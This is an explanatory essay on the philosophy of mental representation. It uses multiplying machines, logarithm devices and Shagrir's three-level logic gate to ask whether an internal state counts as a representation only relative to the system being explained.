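# Interior and exterior representations: does an internal state count as a representation only relative to the system being explained?

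## The question and the terms it needs

Cognitive science explains much of what people, animals and machines can do by supposing that they contain representations, which are inner states that stand for something else. A pattern of activity in a rat's brain may stand for a place in a maze, and a string of bits in a chess program may stand for a position on the board. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation. Part of the disagreement concerns wholes and parts, because almost every system that a scientist might study contains smaller systems and is itself part of a larger one.

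When a customer weighs apples at a supermarket till, the built-in scale produces a figure for the weight, and a second circuit multiplies that figure by the price per kilogram. An engineer who studies only the scale treats the weight figure as the output that a theory of the scale has to explain, while an engineer who studies the whole till treats it as a step in calculating the price, even though the signal on the wire is the same. Is the figure a representation in both studies, and for the same reason? More generally, does an internal state count as a representation only relative to the system being explained?

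### Representations and their job

A *representation* is a state or structure that stands for something and can do so wrongly. Its *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, which in the till is a pattern of voltages. Its *content* is what the vehicle stands for, here the weight of the apples. Suppose the apples weigh one kilogram and the price is three euros a kilogram, but the scale produces the figure 1.2. The second circuit multiplies correctly, and the customer still pays 3.60 euros. The obvious explanation of the overcharge is that the figure was wrong about the apples, and only something with content can be wrong in that way.

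Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, treats the possibility of error as part of the ordinary notion of representation. He thinks a theorist who offered a technical sense of "representation" with no room for misrepresentation would be talking about something else. He is also wary of neat definitions, because they cover too many things. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes a cold beer as input, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates the meal. Newell's definition is also relevant here because it already makes designation relative to a process.

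Ramsey sets theorists a task, the *job description challenge*, rather than giving them a definition of representation. A theory that posits an inner representation must show how the state functions as a representation, and not only as a link in a chain of causes. He compares a biologist who posits a pump in some organ but, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical. That describes a sponge rather than a pump, even if the theory is right about how the organ works. Similarly, a psychologist whose "representation" only passes a signal along has posited a relay. Relays are everywhere, so if they counted as representations, representations would be everywhere too.

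This challenge differs from the question of what fixes a state's content, and Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and that dependence gives the needle its content. The compass serves as a representation because a walker reads the needle to find out which way to go. Somebody could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what a compass is for. In the till, the content question is why the figure stands for the weight of the apples rather than the voltage at the sensor, and the job question is what the rest of the till does with the figure. Ramsey thinks the job question is more pressing for a working scientist, who can leave content to the philosophers for a while but has no representational theory at all unless the representations have a job to do. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*,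 kept the two questions separate and argued that some theories which philosophers treat as rivals answer different ones. The distinction will matter later because moving the boundary of a system might change a state's job without changing its content, or the reverse.

The challenge is to determine whether a given state works in a recognisably representational way. We can describe any process in representational terms, for example by saying that a rock sits still because it believes it should, but we never have to, because the vocabulary of physics covers any physical system. Since this is true of every system, it cannot separate the representational ones from the rest. Ramsey concedes that meeting the challenge calls for a judgment, but this does not by itself make the answer depend on the explainer's interests. Whether a man is bald can also be a judgment call, and the answer does not depend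 on why anybody wants to know.

### Persons and parts

The compass has a walker to read it, but nobody reads the weight figure inside the till or the neurons inside a head. Ramsey takes this difficulty from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a representation needs a user outside it, for whom it is a representation. If the user of an inner representation has to be another mind, the explanation needs a little person in the head, then another in that person's head, and so on. Dennett avoids this regress by dividing the interpreter into less and less capable parts until none of them does anything that requires a mind. On this view, the user of the weight figure is the multiplying circuit, even though it doesn't understand anything about apples.

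That move depends on the difference between describing a person and describing a person's parts. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, treats this as a difference in levels. John's judgment that the sun is bright is a person-level representation because it belongs to John rather than to a part of him. The edge signals that neuroscientists find in the primary visual cortex are sub-personal because they belong to a part of John, and he doesn't know about them.

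Ryder describes followers of Wittgenstein who hold that words such as "believes" apply only to whole persons, so it is a misuse of language to say that a brain area represents an edge. Most cognitive scientists are unpersuaded, because they doubt that intuitions about ordinary usage can overrule a well-supported theory. Some researchers who model the mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change together over time, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that the parts of such a system depend on one another so heavily that it is arbitrary to single out one part as having content. This objection is empirical, and it would fail for any system whose parts turned out to be separable.

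The person/part distinction is independent of the distinction between a system's internal states and its inputs and outputs, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an edge signal that leaves an early stage of vision is an output of that stage, but nobody would ascribe it to the person.

### What a theory explains, and with what

The *explanandum* of a theory is what the theory is meant to explain, and the *explanans* is the proposed explanation. In a theory of the tides, the rise and fall of the sea is the explanandum and the pull of the moon and sun is the explanans.

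In theories of cognition, the standard way of sorting the two comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis in 1982. Ramsey (2007) sets them out in his second chapter, *Representation in classical computational theories*. The computational level specifies the task as a function from inputs to outputs; for the till's second circuit, the function maps a weight and a unit price to their product. The algorithmic level describes the steps that get from input to output and the symbols they operate on, perhaps shifting and adding rows of binary digits. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps: transistors in a till, neurons in an animal. Many algorithms may compute the same function, and an algorithm may have many physical realisations.

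The explanandum changes between the top level and the middle one. A circuit's input is a numeral, a physical token that stands for a number, because a wire cannot carry the number itself. Ramsey therefore says that the theorist has to explain how the system converts representations of numbers into representations of their sums or products. He regards this as the general form of the explanandum across cognitive science, whether the task is parsing a sentence, playing chess or making a diagnosis. He includes theories that explain the conversion with neural networks instead of symbols and rules.

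Putting the task that way makes sense because the circuit can multiply correctly or incorrectly only if its voltages stand for numbers. If it is described only as voltages in and voltages out, no output is better than any other. The form does not fit every system neatly, though. The scale's output is a representation, but its input is not, because the apples on the pan represent nothing. The same is true of a retina and the light that falls on it.

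Explaining how a system converts one representation into another also differs from explaining why either is a representation. The engineer who asks how the till gets from 1.2 to 3.60 assumes that the figures stand for a weight and a price. Ramsey points out that other theories, such as those of memory or mental imagery, try to explain representation itself, though he adds that most models do a little of both.

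### Exterior and interior

An *exterior representation* is an input or output of the whole system, so it is part of what the theory has to explain (the explanandum). An *interior representation* is an input or output of one of the system's parts. The theory posits it to explain how the whole system does its task, so it is part of the explanation (the explanans).

Theories in the classical computational tradition, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, posit many interior representations because they explain by *decomposition*. The theorist splits a task into sub-tasks, assigns each one to a part, and keeps splitting the parts until they are simple enough to describe in physical terms. Ramsey's *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, the third chapter of his book, published online in 2009, derives one notion of inner representation,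 the IO-representation, from this strategy. A multiplying machine will serve as the example for examining his argument for it.

Decomposition also makes the labels "interior" and "exterior" relative, since a part of a system is a system too. The weight figure is exterior to the scale but interior to the till, and the price is exterior to the till but interior to the shop's accounts. The scale itself contains a sensor and a converter that turns the sensor's voltage into digits, so the voltage is exterior to the sensor but interior to the scale. Marr's own theory is structured this way, since the output of one early stage of vision is the input to another.

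Anyone who uses the labels therefore has to specify a *frame*, which consists of a system, its boundary, and the capacity to be explained. The frame has to include the capacity because one system has many. For example, the till also warms the counter, and in a theory of how much heat the till gives off, the weight figure would appear only as an electric current, if at all.

Whether a representation is interior or exterior depends, by definition, on which system is being explained. The main question is whether being a representation at all also depends on that choice. The front door of a flat is an outer door of the flat and an inner door of the building, but it is a door either way. Being a representation may be like being a door, which doesn't depend on the system chosen, or like being an outer door, which does.

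### Three meanings of "depends on the frame"

The claim that a state's status as a representation depends on the frame can mean three things. This report tests all three meanings on each of the seven cases below, from an adding machine to a language model.

On the weakest reading, the frame only helps us find representations that are there anyway. The weight figure stands for a weight whether anybody studies the scale, the till or neither, and taking the till apart is merely how an engineer comes across it. We can call this status *frame-independent*. The dissertation *Whither Internal Representations?* distinguishes representations that have content only because we interpret them from those that have it because they came from a mechanism whose designed or evolved function is to produce things with content. The second kind fits this reading, because where a state came from does not change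 when a scientist redraws a boundary. Ryder also separates the question of whether a system contains representations from the question of whether they belong in an explanation, which protects the reading from a quick refutation. If the weight figure drops out of the theory of the till's heat, it may have no explanatory role there and still be a representation.

On a stronger reading, the status is *system-relative*, meaning that a state is a representation for a particular system, and whether it is one is a fact about that system. Similarly, a man can be an uncle to one child and not to another, regardless of anyone's interests. This reading gains support if states become representations by being used, because a state is always used by something. Some researchers may already think of representation in this way. *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, which discusses a survey of how scientists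 apply the concept, describes a study that varied whether a wider network used some brain activity or the activity merely correlated with a stimulus. The commentary connects the first condition with a "causal role" notion of function, on which a part's function is what it contributes to something that a larger system does. On this view, the same activity could function as a representation in one larger system but not in another.

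On the strongest reading, representational status is *interest-dependent*, meaning that a state has it only because of what an explainer wants to know. Similarly, a plant is a weed because the gardener does not want it there. *Representation Re-construed* leans towards this reading. It proposes that scientists ascribe representations only to systems that they construe as organisms, with goals and with behaviour that serves those goals. One of its examples is Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans in a laboratory at MIT. The paper suggests that the more willing people are to see Herbert as a creature, the more willing they are to treat its sensor states as representing cans. By its own account, however, the proposal concerns the mind of the ascriber more than the system. It therefore gives only limited support to the strongest reading, since people may differ over what they are ready to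 call a representation while the facts about Herbert stay the same. Frances Egan's account of content, which belongs with the case of edge detection, gives the explainer's purposes a more precise role.

Dennett is hard to place between these readings. He holds that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict it better or more simply. Ramsey takes this to mean that only usefulness separates representational from non-representational systems, which sounds interest-dependent. Ryder stresses that, for Dennett, real patterns in the thing's behaviour make the treatment legitimate. Treating a simple thermostat as a believer gains us nothing over knowing what it is designed to do, but the gain is large for a dog that hears its owner announce a walk, because of how the dog behaves.

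Interests play some part on every reading, since they lead people to choose one frame over another. An engineer may look into the scale because a customer complained about the bill, but the complaint only explains why she asks; it doesn't make her answer true. System-relative status differs from interest-dependent status in what remains to be found out once she has chosen a frame. If the figure plays its role in the till whether or not anyone asks about tills, its status is relative to the till. But if where the till ends, or which of its capacities the figure serves, is settled only by somebody finding one way of dividing things up useful, the figure's status depends on that person.

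## A multiplying machine built from an adder

A machine that can only add numbers can still multiply them by adding repeatedly. To work out 3 × 4, it starts a running total at zero and adds 3 four times, giving 3, 6, 9 and then 12. It needs an adder, a register (a small store that holds the running total between rounds) and a counter that stops the process after four rounds. The person using the machine sees only the inputs, 3 and 4, and the result, 12.

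The register holds 6 after the second round. For an engineer studying only the adder, the 6 is an output, the sum of 3 and 3, but for one studying the multiplier it is an inner state, two rounds short of the answer. The 6 is therefore exterior to the adder and interior to the multiplier.

Moving the boundary also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a fault in the register turns the 6 into a 7 after the second round. In the third round the adder receives 7 and 3 and produces 10. That is the correct output for the adder, but it is wrong as the multiplier's running total, which should be 9 after three rounds, and the machine will finish with 13. The voltages are the same in both descriptions and stand for ten in both, but each description sets a different standard for them to meet.

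### Cummins's bridge

Ramsey's argument starts from an account of how a physical device can add, given that numbers are not physical things. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) gave this account in *Interpretational Semantics*, using an ordinary adding machine. The user presses clear, a number, plus, another number and equals, and a display appears. Each sequence of key presses produces one display, and Cummins says that the machine *satisfies* this function from presses to displays. The machine *instantiates* addition because the presses can be read as pairs of numbers, and the displays as numbers, so that the display always gives the sum.

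Cummins's diagram of this reminds him of Tower Bridge in London. The upper span runs from a pair of numbers to their sum, and the lower span runs from key presses to a display. The towers represent the interpretation, which connects each physical state to what it stands for.

The same idea can be put as a formula. Let φ be the machine's transition, which takes an input state s to an output state φ(s). Let f be a function such as addition or multiplication, and let r be the reading, which assigns to each state the thing it stands for. The machine computes f if, for every input state s,

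r(φ(s)) = f(r(s)).

In other words, reading the machine's output gives the same result as reading its input and then applying f. Cummins's own condition is slightly stricter, because it requires that a state be the machine's output if and only if it stands for the right number. A machine that could show four as either "4" or "04" would fail his condition but pass the one above.

Cummins holds that all it takes for an adding machine to represent numbers is that its states can be read so that it adds. A display shaped like a 5 means five to us, but it need not stand for five in the machine. If somebody had mislabelled the keys and crossed the wires of the display, we could still find out which states stood for which numbers by looking for a reading on which the machine adds. An archaeologist who dug up an unfamiliar device, and knew from documents that it was an adding machine, would have to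 do the same before she could use it. For Cummins, then, there is an important sense in which the machine represents numbers because it adds, and not the other way round.

### Ramsey's argument for interior representations

Cummins's picture has towers only at the two ends. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, changed the diagram to include inner sub-routines and their representational states, which in effect adds towers in the middle of the river. His preface summarises the argument for them, as do two of his critics, Morgan (2013) in *Representations gone mental* and Sprevak (2011) in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The version below combines these three accounts and applies the argument to the multiplier.

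1. The theory has to explain how a system converts some representations into others, here a 3 and a 4 on the keys into a 12 on the display.
2. A classical theory explains the conversion by decomposition. It claims that the system has parts that carry out simpler conversions, as the adder does in the multiplier.
3. A part carries out a sub-task of this kind only if its inputs and outputs stand for the things that the sub-task is about. Only numbers have sums, so a circuit adds only if its voltages stand for numbers.
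4. Some of these inputs and outputs lie inside the whole system.

So if the theory is true, the system contains interior representations. Ramsey calls them *IO-representations* (IO for input-output) and thinks they meet the job description challenge. The 6's job is to be the sum the adder produces in one round and the number it adds to in the next.

The conclusion applies only to what a machine contains if it multiplies by adding. A machine that multiplies in some other way may contain nothing of the kind. Ramsey had already allowed for this in *Representation in classical computational theories*, where he treats it as an open question whether the machinery between input and output involves any representations.

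That chapter also discusses a rival proposal by the philosopher Stephen Stich, who argued that psychology could describe inner symbols by their form alone and leave out what they stand for. An engineer could describe the multiplier this way. She could list every transition of the register's voltages and predict every display without mentioning a number, but she could not explain from her list why the display always shows the product. It does so because b copies of a add up to a × b, and this fact of arithmetic applies to the register only if the register's states stand for numbers. Treating those states as representations therefore meets Ramsey's requirement that talk of representation provide something a purely formal description lacks.

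We can now put the middle tower into the formula. Divide the machine's work into an opening stage φ₁, which covers the first two rounds, and a closing stage φ₂, which covers the rest. If the keys say a and b, with b at least 2, the opening stage leaves the machine holding three things: the number a, a running total of 2a, and a count of b − 2 rounds still to go. So

f₁(a, b) = (a, 2a, b − 2) and f₂(a, t, n) = t + a × n.

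For 3 × 4 the middle state is (3, 6, 2), and the closing stage gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. Let m be the reading of the middle states. The two stages compute their functions if

m(φ₁(s)) = f₁(r(s)) and r(φ₂(u)) = f₂(m(u)),

where u is any middle state. Putting φ₁(s) in place of u gives r(φ₂(φ₁(s))) = f₂(f₁(r(s))), which is the condition for the whole machine. Two short bridges that share a middle tower thus make one long bridge.

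### Where the decomposition ends

The adder, too, has parts: a small circuit for each column of digits. Each circuit contains logic gates, and each gate contains transistors. Palmer and Kimchi (1986) list this kind of analysis among five assumptions that they say almost all information-processing psychologists share. They restrict it to complex (nonprimitive) mental events.

Cummins explains primitive steps by distinguishing computing a function from merely satisfying it. A set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings but computes nothing. Computing a function means executing a program whose elementary steps are functions the machine merely satisfies, as the mousetrap does. No supervisor has to keep the steps in order, because the result of one step triggers the next.

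Dennett's regress of little people in the head also ends at steps as simple as a mousetrap. Ramsey's argument draws on the philosopher John Haugeland as well as on Cummins, and it inherits the same stopping point. A transistor's input and output may count as interior representations for the gate that contains it, but the transistor has no interior representations of its own, because physics explains why it switches without reference to any sub-task.

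### What the middle state stands for

Ramsey's argument needs the register's states to stand for numbers. It does not follow that the task of the whole machine settles which numbers they stand for. Let h be any one-to-one recoding of the middle values, which means that it never gives two of them the same new value, so that a reverse rule h⁻¹ can undo it. Write f₂∘f₁ for "apply f₁, then f₂". Then

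f₂∘f₁ = (f₂∘h⁻¹)∘(h∘f₁),

because h⁻¹ undoes h in the middle. Anyone who replaces the reading m with h∘m can still describe the machine as multiplying in two stages. The opening stage now computes h∘f₁ and the closing stage computes f₂∘h⁻¹.

If h adds 10 to the running total, for example, the register state that we read as 6 now stands for 16. The opening stage doubles the 3 and adds 10, and the closing stage subtracts the 10 and adds 3 twice more. The wiring and the machine's answers are unchanged, so the exterior function doesn't fix what the middle state stands for.

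The new values need not be numbers. Cummins considers reading an adding machine so that the display "5" stands for Richard Nixon. On this reading, the machine computes a strange function instead of addition, one that gives Nixon whenever the two numbers add up to five. Cummins thinks this function is plainly contrived, though he admits he has no general account of what is wrong with it. Interior states are more open to such readings than displays are. If the 6 in the register stood for Nixon, and the closing stage turned Nixon, a 3 and a 2 into 12, the machine as a whole would still multiply.

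Cummins's remedy is to allow only *direct* interpretations, in which the machine does the computing rather than the person interpreting it. This rules out interpreting an adding machine as a multiplier. The machine shows "4" for 2 and 2, which is also their product, but it shows "4" again for 1 and 3, whose product is 3. To get the right products, the interpreter would have to work them out himself and ignore the display. Similarly, a machine that computes x + y does not compute 2π(x + y), because the interpreter would have to multiply by 2π.

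Cummins says he cannot define directness, but he suggests that it should depend on something like the complexity of the reading itself. That would exclude Nixon and probably the extra 10. Directness can't depend on how hard the interpreter finds the reading, since a machine that adds in base 3 is still an adding machine even if its owner finds the conversion as hard as the sum.

It would not exclude every rival, as a machine that multiplies using logarithms shows. The logarithm of a number is the power to which we must raise 10 to get that number, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. To multiply 3 by 4, the machine looks up their logarithms, 0.4771 and 0.6021, and its adder produces 1.0792. A last stage raises 10 to that power, which gives 12.

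We have described the middle state as standing for 1.0792. Now let h be the rule "raise 10 to this power". On the recoded reading, the same state stands for 12, the part we called an adder is a multiplier, and the last stage only rewrites the answer in ordinary notation. People who used slide rules read them in this second way. They added lengths, but the scales were marked with the numbers whose logarithms those lengths measured. Both readings are simple, and neither looks contrived. Cummins would say that the inner part is an adder under one interpretation and a multiplier under the other, and that one good interpretation doesn't spoil the explanation another provides.

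Repeated addition allows fewer rival readings, because the register that holds the 6 also holds the final answer. If the user asks for 3 × 2, the machine stops after the second round, and the register state is an output that must stand for six. Someone who reads the same state as 16 in the middle of 3 × 4 would therefore be making the reading depend on the context as well as on the state, which comes close to the trick of ignoring the display. If we insist on one reading for each register state, the 6 can only stand for six. This requirement does not rule out rival readings of the logarithm machine's middle states, because the machine never displays them.

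### Finding out which machine it is

At least four kinds of machine can multiply 3 by 4, and they differ in what happens between the keys and the display.

| Machine | Between the keys and the 12 | Time needed | Effect of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated addition | Running totals 3, 6, 9 | Grows with the size of the multiplier | Raising the total from 6 to 7 gives 13 |
| Look-up table | No intermediate result; the machine finds a stored 12 in row 3, column 4 | About the same for every product | Changing one stored entry spoils only that product |
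| Logarithms | 0.4771 and 0.6021, then 1.0792 | About the same for every product | Adding 0.1 to the sum gives about 15.1 |
| Binary gates | Partial products 4 and 8, one for each digit of 3 (binary 11) | Grows with the number of digits | Flipping one digit of a partial product changes the answer by a power of two |

The 6 occurs in only one of the four. As long as the machines answer correctly and we don't multiply by zero (which the logarithm machine can't do, because zero has no logarithm), their answers alone can't show which machine is which. Ramsey's argument can't show this either, because he takes the decomposition as given in his second premise.

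Timing is one source of evidence about how the machine multiplies. Cummins mentions that the time a machine takes to multiply by successive addition increases linearly with the multiplier. Computing 3 × 40 takes forty rounds, compared with four for 3 × 4, and an engineer with a stopwatch could measure the difference without opening the case.

Errors are another clue to how the machine multiplies. If it adds four-figure logarithms, it will get about 56,208 for 123 × 457 instead of 56,211. If it adds 123 repeatedly and skips a round, it will be off by 123.

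Changing the state is the most direct test because it shows whether later parts of the machine use it. If the multiplier keeps a running total, raising that total by 1 should raise the answer by 1, whatever numbers are being multiplied. A look-up table has no running total to raise, however we describe it, so whether a multiplier works by repeated addition is a fact about the machine.

These experiments can't distinguish between readings that differ only by a recoding. When the engineer raises the register from 6 to 7 on one reading, she raises it from 16 to 17 on the other, and both readings predict a 13. Cummins makes a similar point against the idea that a state's content is whatever the larger system uses it for. Using the state in a larger computation only adds more steps to interpret, and rival readings can cover those steps too. He imagines a trash-collecting robot that would do just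 as well if its inner states stood for numbers instead of things around it, so long as the numbers and the things had the same structure.

In the multiplier's case, then, the frame changes what has to be shown. An engineer explaining the adder takes it as part of the task that the 6 stands for six, while for an engineer explaining the multiplier this is part of a hypothesis that stopwatch timings could refute. Both engineers call the state a representation because a part that adds produced it. The multiplier makes the 6 interior, and it also limits what the 6 can stand for, because it uses the same register for its answers.

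If somebody removed the adder and left it running on a bench, its output would still represent six by Cummins's standard, because the circuit could still be interpreted as adding. Someone who thinks a representation needs a user would disagree, since nothing on the bench uses the result. On that stricter view, the state is a representation only relative to a system that uses it.

### Objections to the argument

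In a footnote he describes as a rough sketch, Morgan objects that Ramsey has misunderstood decomposition. As Morgan reports Ramsey's argument, the sub-processes deal with the same subject matter as the capacity they are meant to explain. Morgan thinks this defeats the purpose of dividing a system into homunculi, the little people of Dennett's regress. The division is supposed to eliminate them by explaining the system through lower parts that do not handle representations of the things the whole system deals with.

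The multiplier shows that this is too strong. Its adder also deals with numbers, but no regress follows, because adding is easier than multiplying. A regress would threaten if one of the parts had to multiply. The theorist needs the parts to be less capable than the whole, which they can be while still dealing with numbers.

Morgan's objection is stronger at lower levels. A gate in the binary machine handles single digits, and its output does not stand for three, four or twelve. Ramsey can accept this if his third premise means only that a part's states stand for whatever its own sub-task is about. But then we can no longer infer what the lower-level states represent from the task of the whole machine.

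When the task is about something other than numbers, Ramsey could also reply with a distinction from Egan's *How to think about mental content*, which gives *mathematical* content and *cognitive* content different roles in computational theories. In the supermarket till, the figure on the wire could then have the number 1.2 as its mathematical content and the weight of the apples as its cognitive content. The multiplying circuit needs only the number. Morgan would get the change of subject he asks for, and the circuit's inputs would still be representations.

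In his review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini doubts that decomposition alone gives a strong enough notion of representation. He would supplement it with something like functional indication, on which a state represents a thing if the system has recruited the state because it carries information about that thing. Ramsey replied in the review's comments that indication does not answer the job question.

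The recoding result supports Piccinini up to a point. Decomposition can leave a middle state's content open, as in the logarithm machine, so something else must determine it. Indication would not do so there, because the sum of the logarithms is 1.0792 exactly when the product is 12, so a state that carries one piece of information also carries the other. Indication would be more useful in the till, where a sensor connects the weight figure to the apples on this scale rather than those on the next.

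Sprevak accepts the argument but gives its conclusion a more modest reading. He says that computations by their nature take representations as inputs and produce them as outputs, and that their steps are often computations too. These smaller computations need inputs and outputs of their own, so a theory that explains thinking by computation is committed to interior representations. On this reading, "IO-representation" names one way a theory can be committed to representations, not a special type of representation. The same state might also qualify as an S-representation, Ramsey's name for an element of an inner model. This seems right about the 6, since calling it an IO-representation identifies only its place in a computation.

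Recipes challenge the idea that computations inherently involve representations. Cummins treats a recipe for hollandaise sauce as a program that breaks a complicated task into simple steps. As the eggs are turned into sauce, the half-finished sauce passes from one step to the next, much as the 6 does, but it doesn't stand for anything. Being passed from step to step is therefore not enough to make something an interior representation.

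Ramsey's third premise keeps his argument from applying to a saucepan. The cook's sub-tasks involve eggs and butter, which she can put in the pan. But nobody can put a number into a register, so a machine whose adder has a sub-task about numbers has to work with something that stands for them.

Cummins draws the line differently. He says we call the things that a program works on representations when it is important to see the computation as an instantiation of something else. He grants that we could treat the ingredients of a recipe as symbols too, though nobody does. What is important to see depends partly on what we want to understand, so what we call a representation does too. But once the question is how the machine multiplies, the engineer's interests can't make it true that a machine keeps a running total if it looks its answers up in a table.

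## A logic gate that can be read as AND or as OR

Engineers build adders from logic gates, small circuits that work with two digits, 0 and 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. In the multiplier's register, it was clear which voltages counted as the same state, and recoding changed only what that state stood for. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), the philosopher Oron Shagrir described a gate whose voltages can be grouped into digits in more than one way.

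### Three levels of voltage

The output of Shagrir's gate is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The table uses the voltages from Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), where low is 0–3 volts, middle is 4–6 and high is 7–10. The last two columns of the table translate each row into digits in two ways.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If only low counts as 0 |
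|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Middle | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Low | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Middle | High | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle | Middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle | Low | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | High | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | Middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
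| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column groups low with middle. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. The fifth column groups middle with high, which makes the output 0 only when both inputs are 0, so this is an OR gate.

To put this as a formula, let g(x, y) be the gate's output for input levels x and y. Let p be the grouping that turns high into 1 and the other levels into 0, and let q be the grouping that turns low into 0 and the other levels into 1. Then, for every pair of levels,

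p(g(x, y)) = p(x) AND p(y) and q(g(x, y)) = q(x) OR q(y).

Both equations have the same form as the condition we used for the adding machine to compute a function, and the gate satisfies both at once.

Only two of the three possible groupings are consistent with the gate's physics. The third puts low and high together as 0 and makes middle 1. Two lows give a low, but a low and a high give a middle, so the inputs 0 and 0 would sometimes produce 0 and sometimes 1. Shagrir's claim is much weaker than the philosopher John Searle's suggestion that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

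The choice of grouping also affects larger devices that contain such gates. Shagrir places this gate beside a second three-level gate, which on the first grouping outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together they add two binary digits, so 1 and 1 give the outputs 1 and 0, which is two in binary. On the second grouping, both gates are OR gates, and 1 and 1 give 1 and 1. The two groupings could give a bigger circuit the same overall function, but Shagrir cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that this is very unlikely once there are five or more such gates. The proof appears in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, where they argue that the dynamics of a physical system often fail to determine which function it computes.

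Philosophers had also discussed a simpler gate with only two voltage levels. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, reports an example from Mark Sprevak's *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representations* (2010), in which the gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, but an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. The two voltages remain distinct digits on both readings, and only their labels are swapped. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that the literature had conflated two phenomena. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, locates one in how we interpret the vehicles and the other in how we group physical states into vehicles. Grouping is the more serious problem for a theory of representation, because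 until we settle it we do not know which things are supposed to do the representing.

### One gate in two machines

Suppose a warehouse has two smoke detectors. Each sends a low voltage for clean air, a middle voltage for some smoke and a high voltage for heavy smoke. Both feed into Shagrir's gate, and the gate's output wire splits. One branch goes to a bell that rings above 3.5 volts, and the other to a sprinkler valve that opens only above 6.5 volts.

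The bell rings if either detector finds any smoke, and the sprinklers come on only if both find heavy smoke. The gate therefore works as an OR gate in the bell system and as an AND gate in the sprinkler system at the same time, through the same wire. If one detector finds heavy smoke and the other finds none, the output might be 5 volts, which counts as 1 for the bell and 0 for the sprinkler valve.

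What counts as an error also differs between the two systems. If a fault raises the output from 1 volt to 5 volts in clean air, the bell sounds a false alarm. The sprinkler system's digits contain no error, because 1 volt and 5 volts both count as 0 in that system.

### The argument for content

Shagrir uses his gate to defend the *semantic view* of computation, which holds that what a system computes depends partly on the content of its states. He argues that because a system may implement several formal structures, scientists who classify it by what it computes must choose among them, and they choose the structure that underlies the task they are explaining. He imagines two people, Mary and Paul, whose visual systems derive depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. If one of Mary's neurons turned out to have a third stable level, her visual system might implement a structure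 that Paul's does not. Vision scientists would still give both systems the same computational description. If they counted every structure, they might never find two people to whom the same theory applied.

The gate's voltages are the same on both readings, so something else has to determine which structure counts. Shagrir also rules out the devices that carry signals in and out, because replacing the smoke detectors with others that work differently but send the same signals would not change what the gate computes. By elimination, he concludes that content determines the structure. If low and middle stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the gate computes AND. If it moves to a place where middle also stands for oranges, it computes OR. Changing the fruits to colours throughout would make no difference, because all that matters is which levels share a content.

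He adds that we normally describe tasks by their content anyway, as when we say that a machine works out 34 + 56, the next move of the white queen, or the shape of an object. Sprevak makes a related point about gates. An electrical gate and a hydraulic one may both compute AND, although volts and water pressure have nothing physical in common. Fresco (2021) explains in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* that Sprevak thinks their inputs and outputs are equivalent because they represent the same things. The content Sprevak requires may be no more than a 0 or a 1.

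The warehouse alarm doesn't refute the semantic view, because Shagrir allows one system to have more than one task. In a footnote, he considers a device that draws the duck-rabbit, a picture that people can see as either animal. The device might compute one structure in drawing a duck, another in drawing a rabbit, and perhaps a third in drawing the ambiguous picture.

But the alarm raises a question about where the difference in content comes from. In his examples, Shagrir usually takes a state's content to be whatever it reliably correlates with. The 5 volts on the wire correlate with the same conditions in the warehouse whichever branch we follow, so this correlation cannot make 5 volts a 1 for the bell and a 0 for the valve. The difference comes from how the bell and the valve respond. Shagrir doesn't commit to one theory of content, and he could adopt one that takes use into account.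 But then facts about use would determine which function the gate computes, and we might ask why we need to mention content at all.

### Letting the surroundings decide

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that we can identify which of several computations a device performs without saying what anything represents. He agrees with Shagrir that facts outside the device can settle this, but holds that they are facts about its function in a larger mechanism. For the bell, we need only say that it responds to middle and high in the same way. Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* similarly argues that the external facts that determine how such a device reacts are causal, and that they may support a description in terms of content without that content explaining the behaviour.

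Piccinini also argues that even if content defines a system's task, it need not define the computational states that explain how the system performs it, because an explanation and what it explains need not be individuated in the same way. So even if the whole alarm's inputs and outputs are about smoke, it does not follow that the interior wire represents anything about smoke.

Shagrir replies with a case in which the larger mechanism has no sharp threshold. Suppose the gate drives an arm that stays still at low, moves a little at middle and moves a lot at high. The gate computes OR if a small movement counts as moving, and AND if it doesn't. The arm's physical behaviour does not determine which function the gate computes. We could change the alarm in the same way by replacing the bell with a siren that is silent at low, soft at middle and loud at high.

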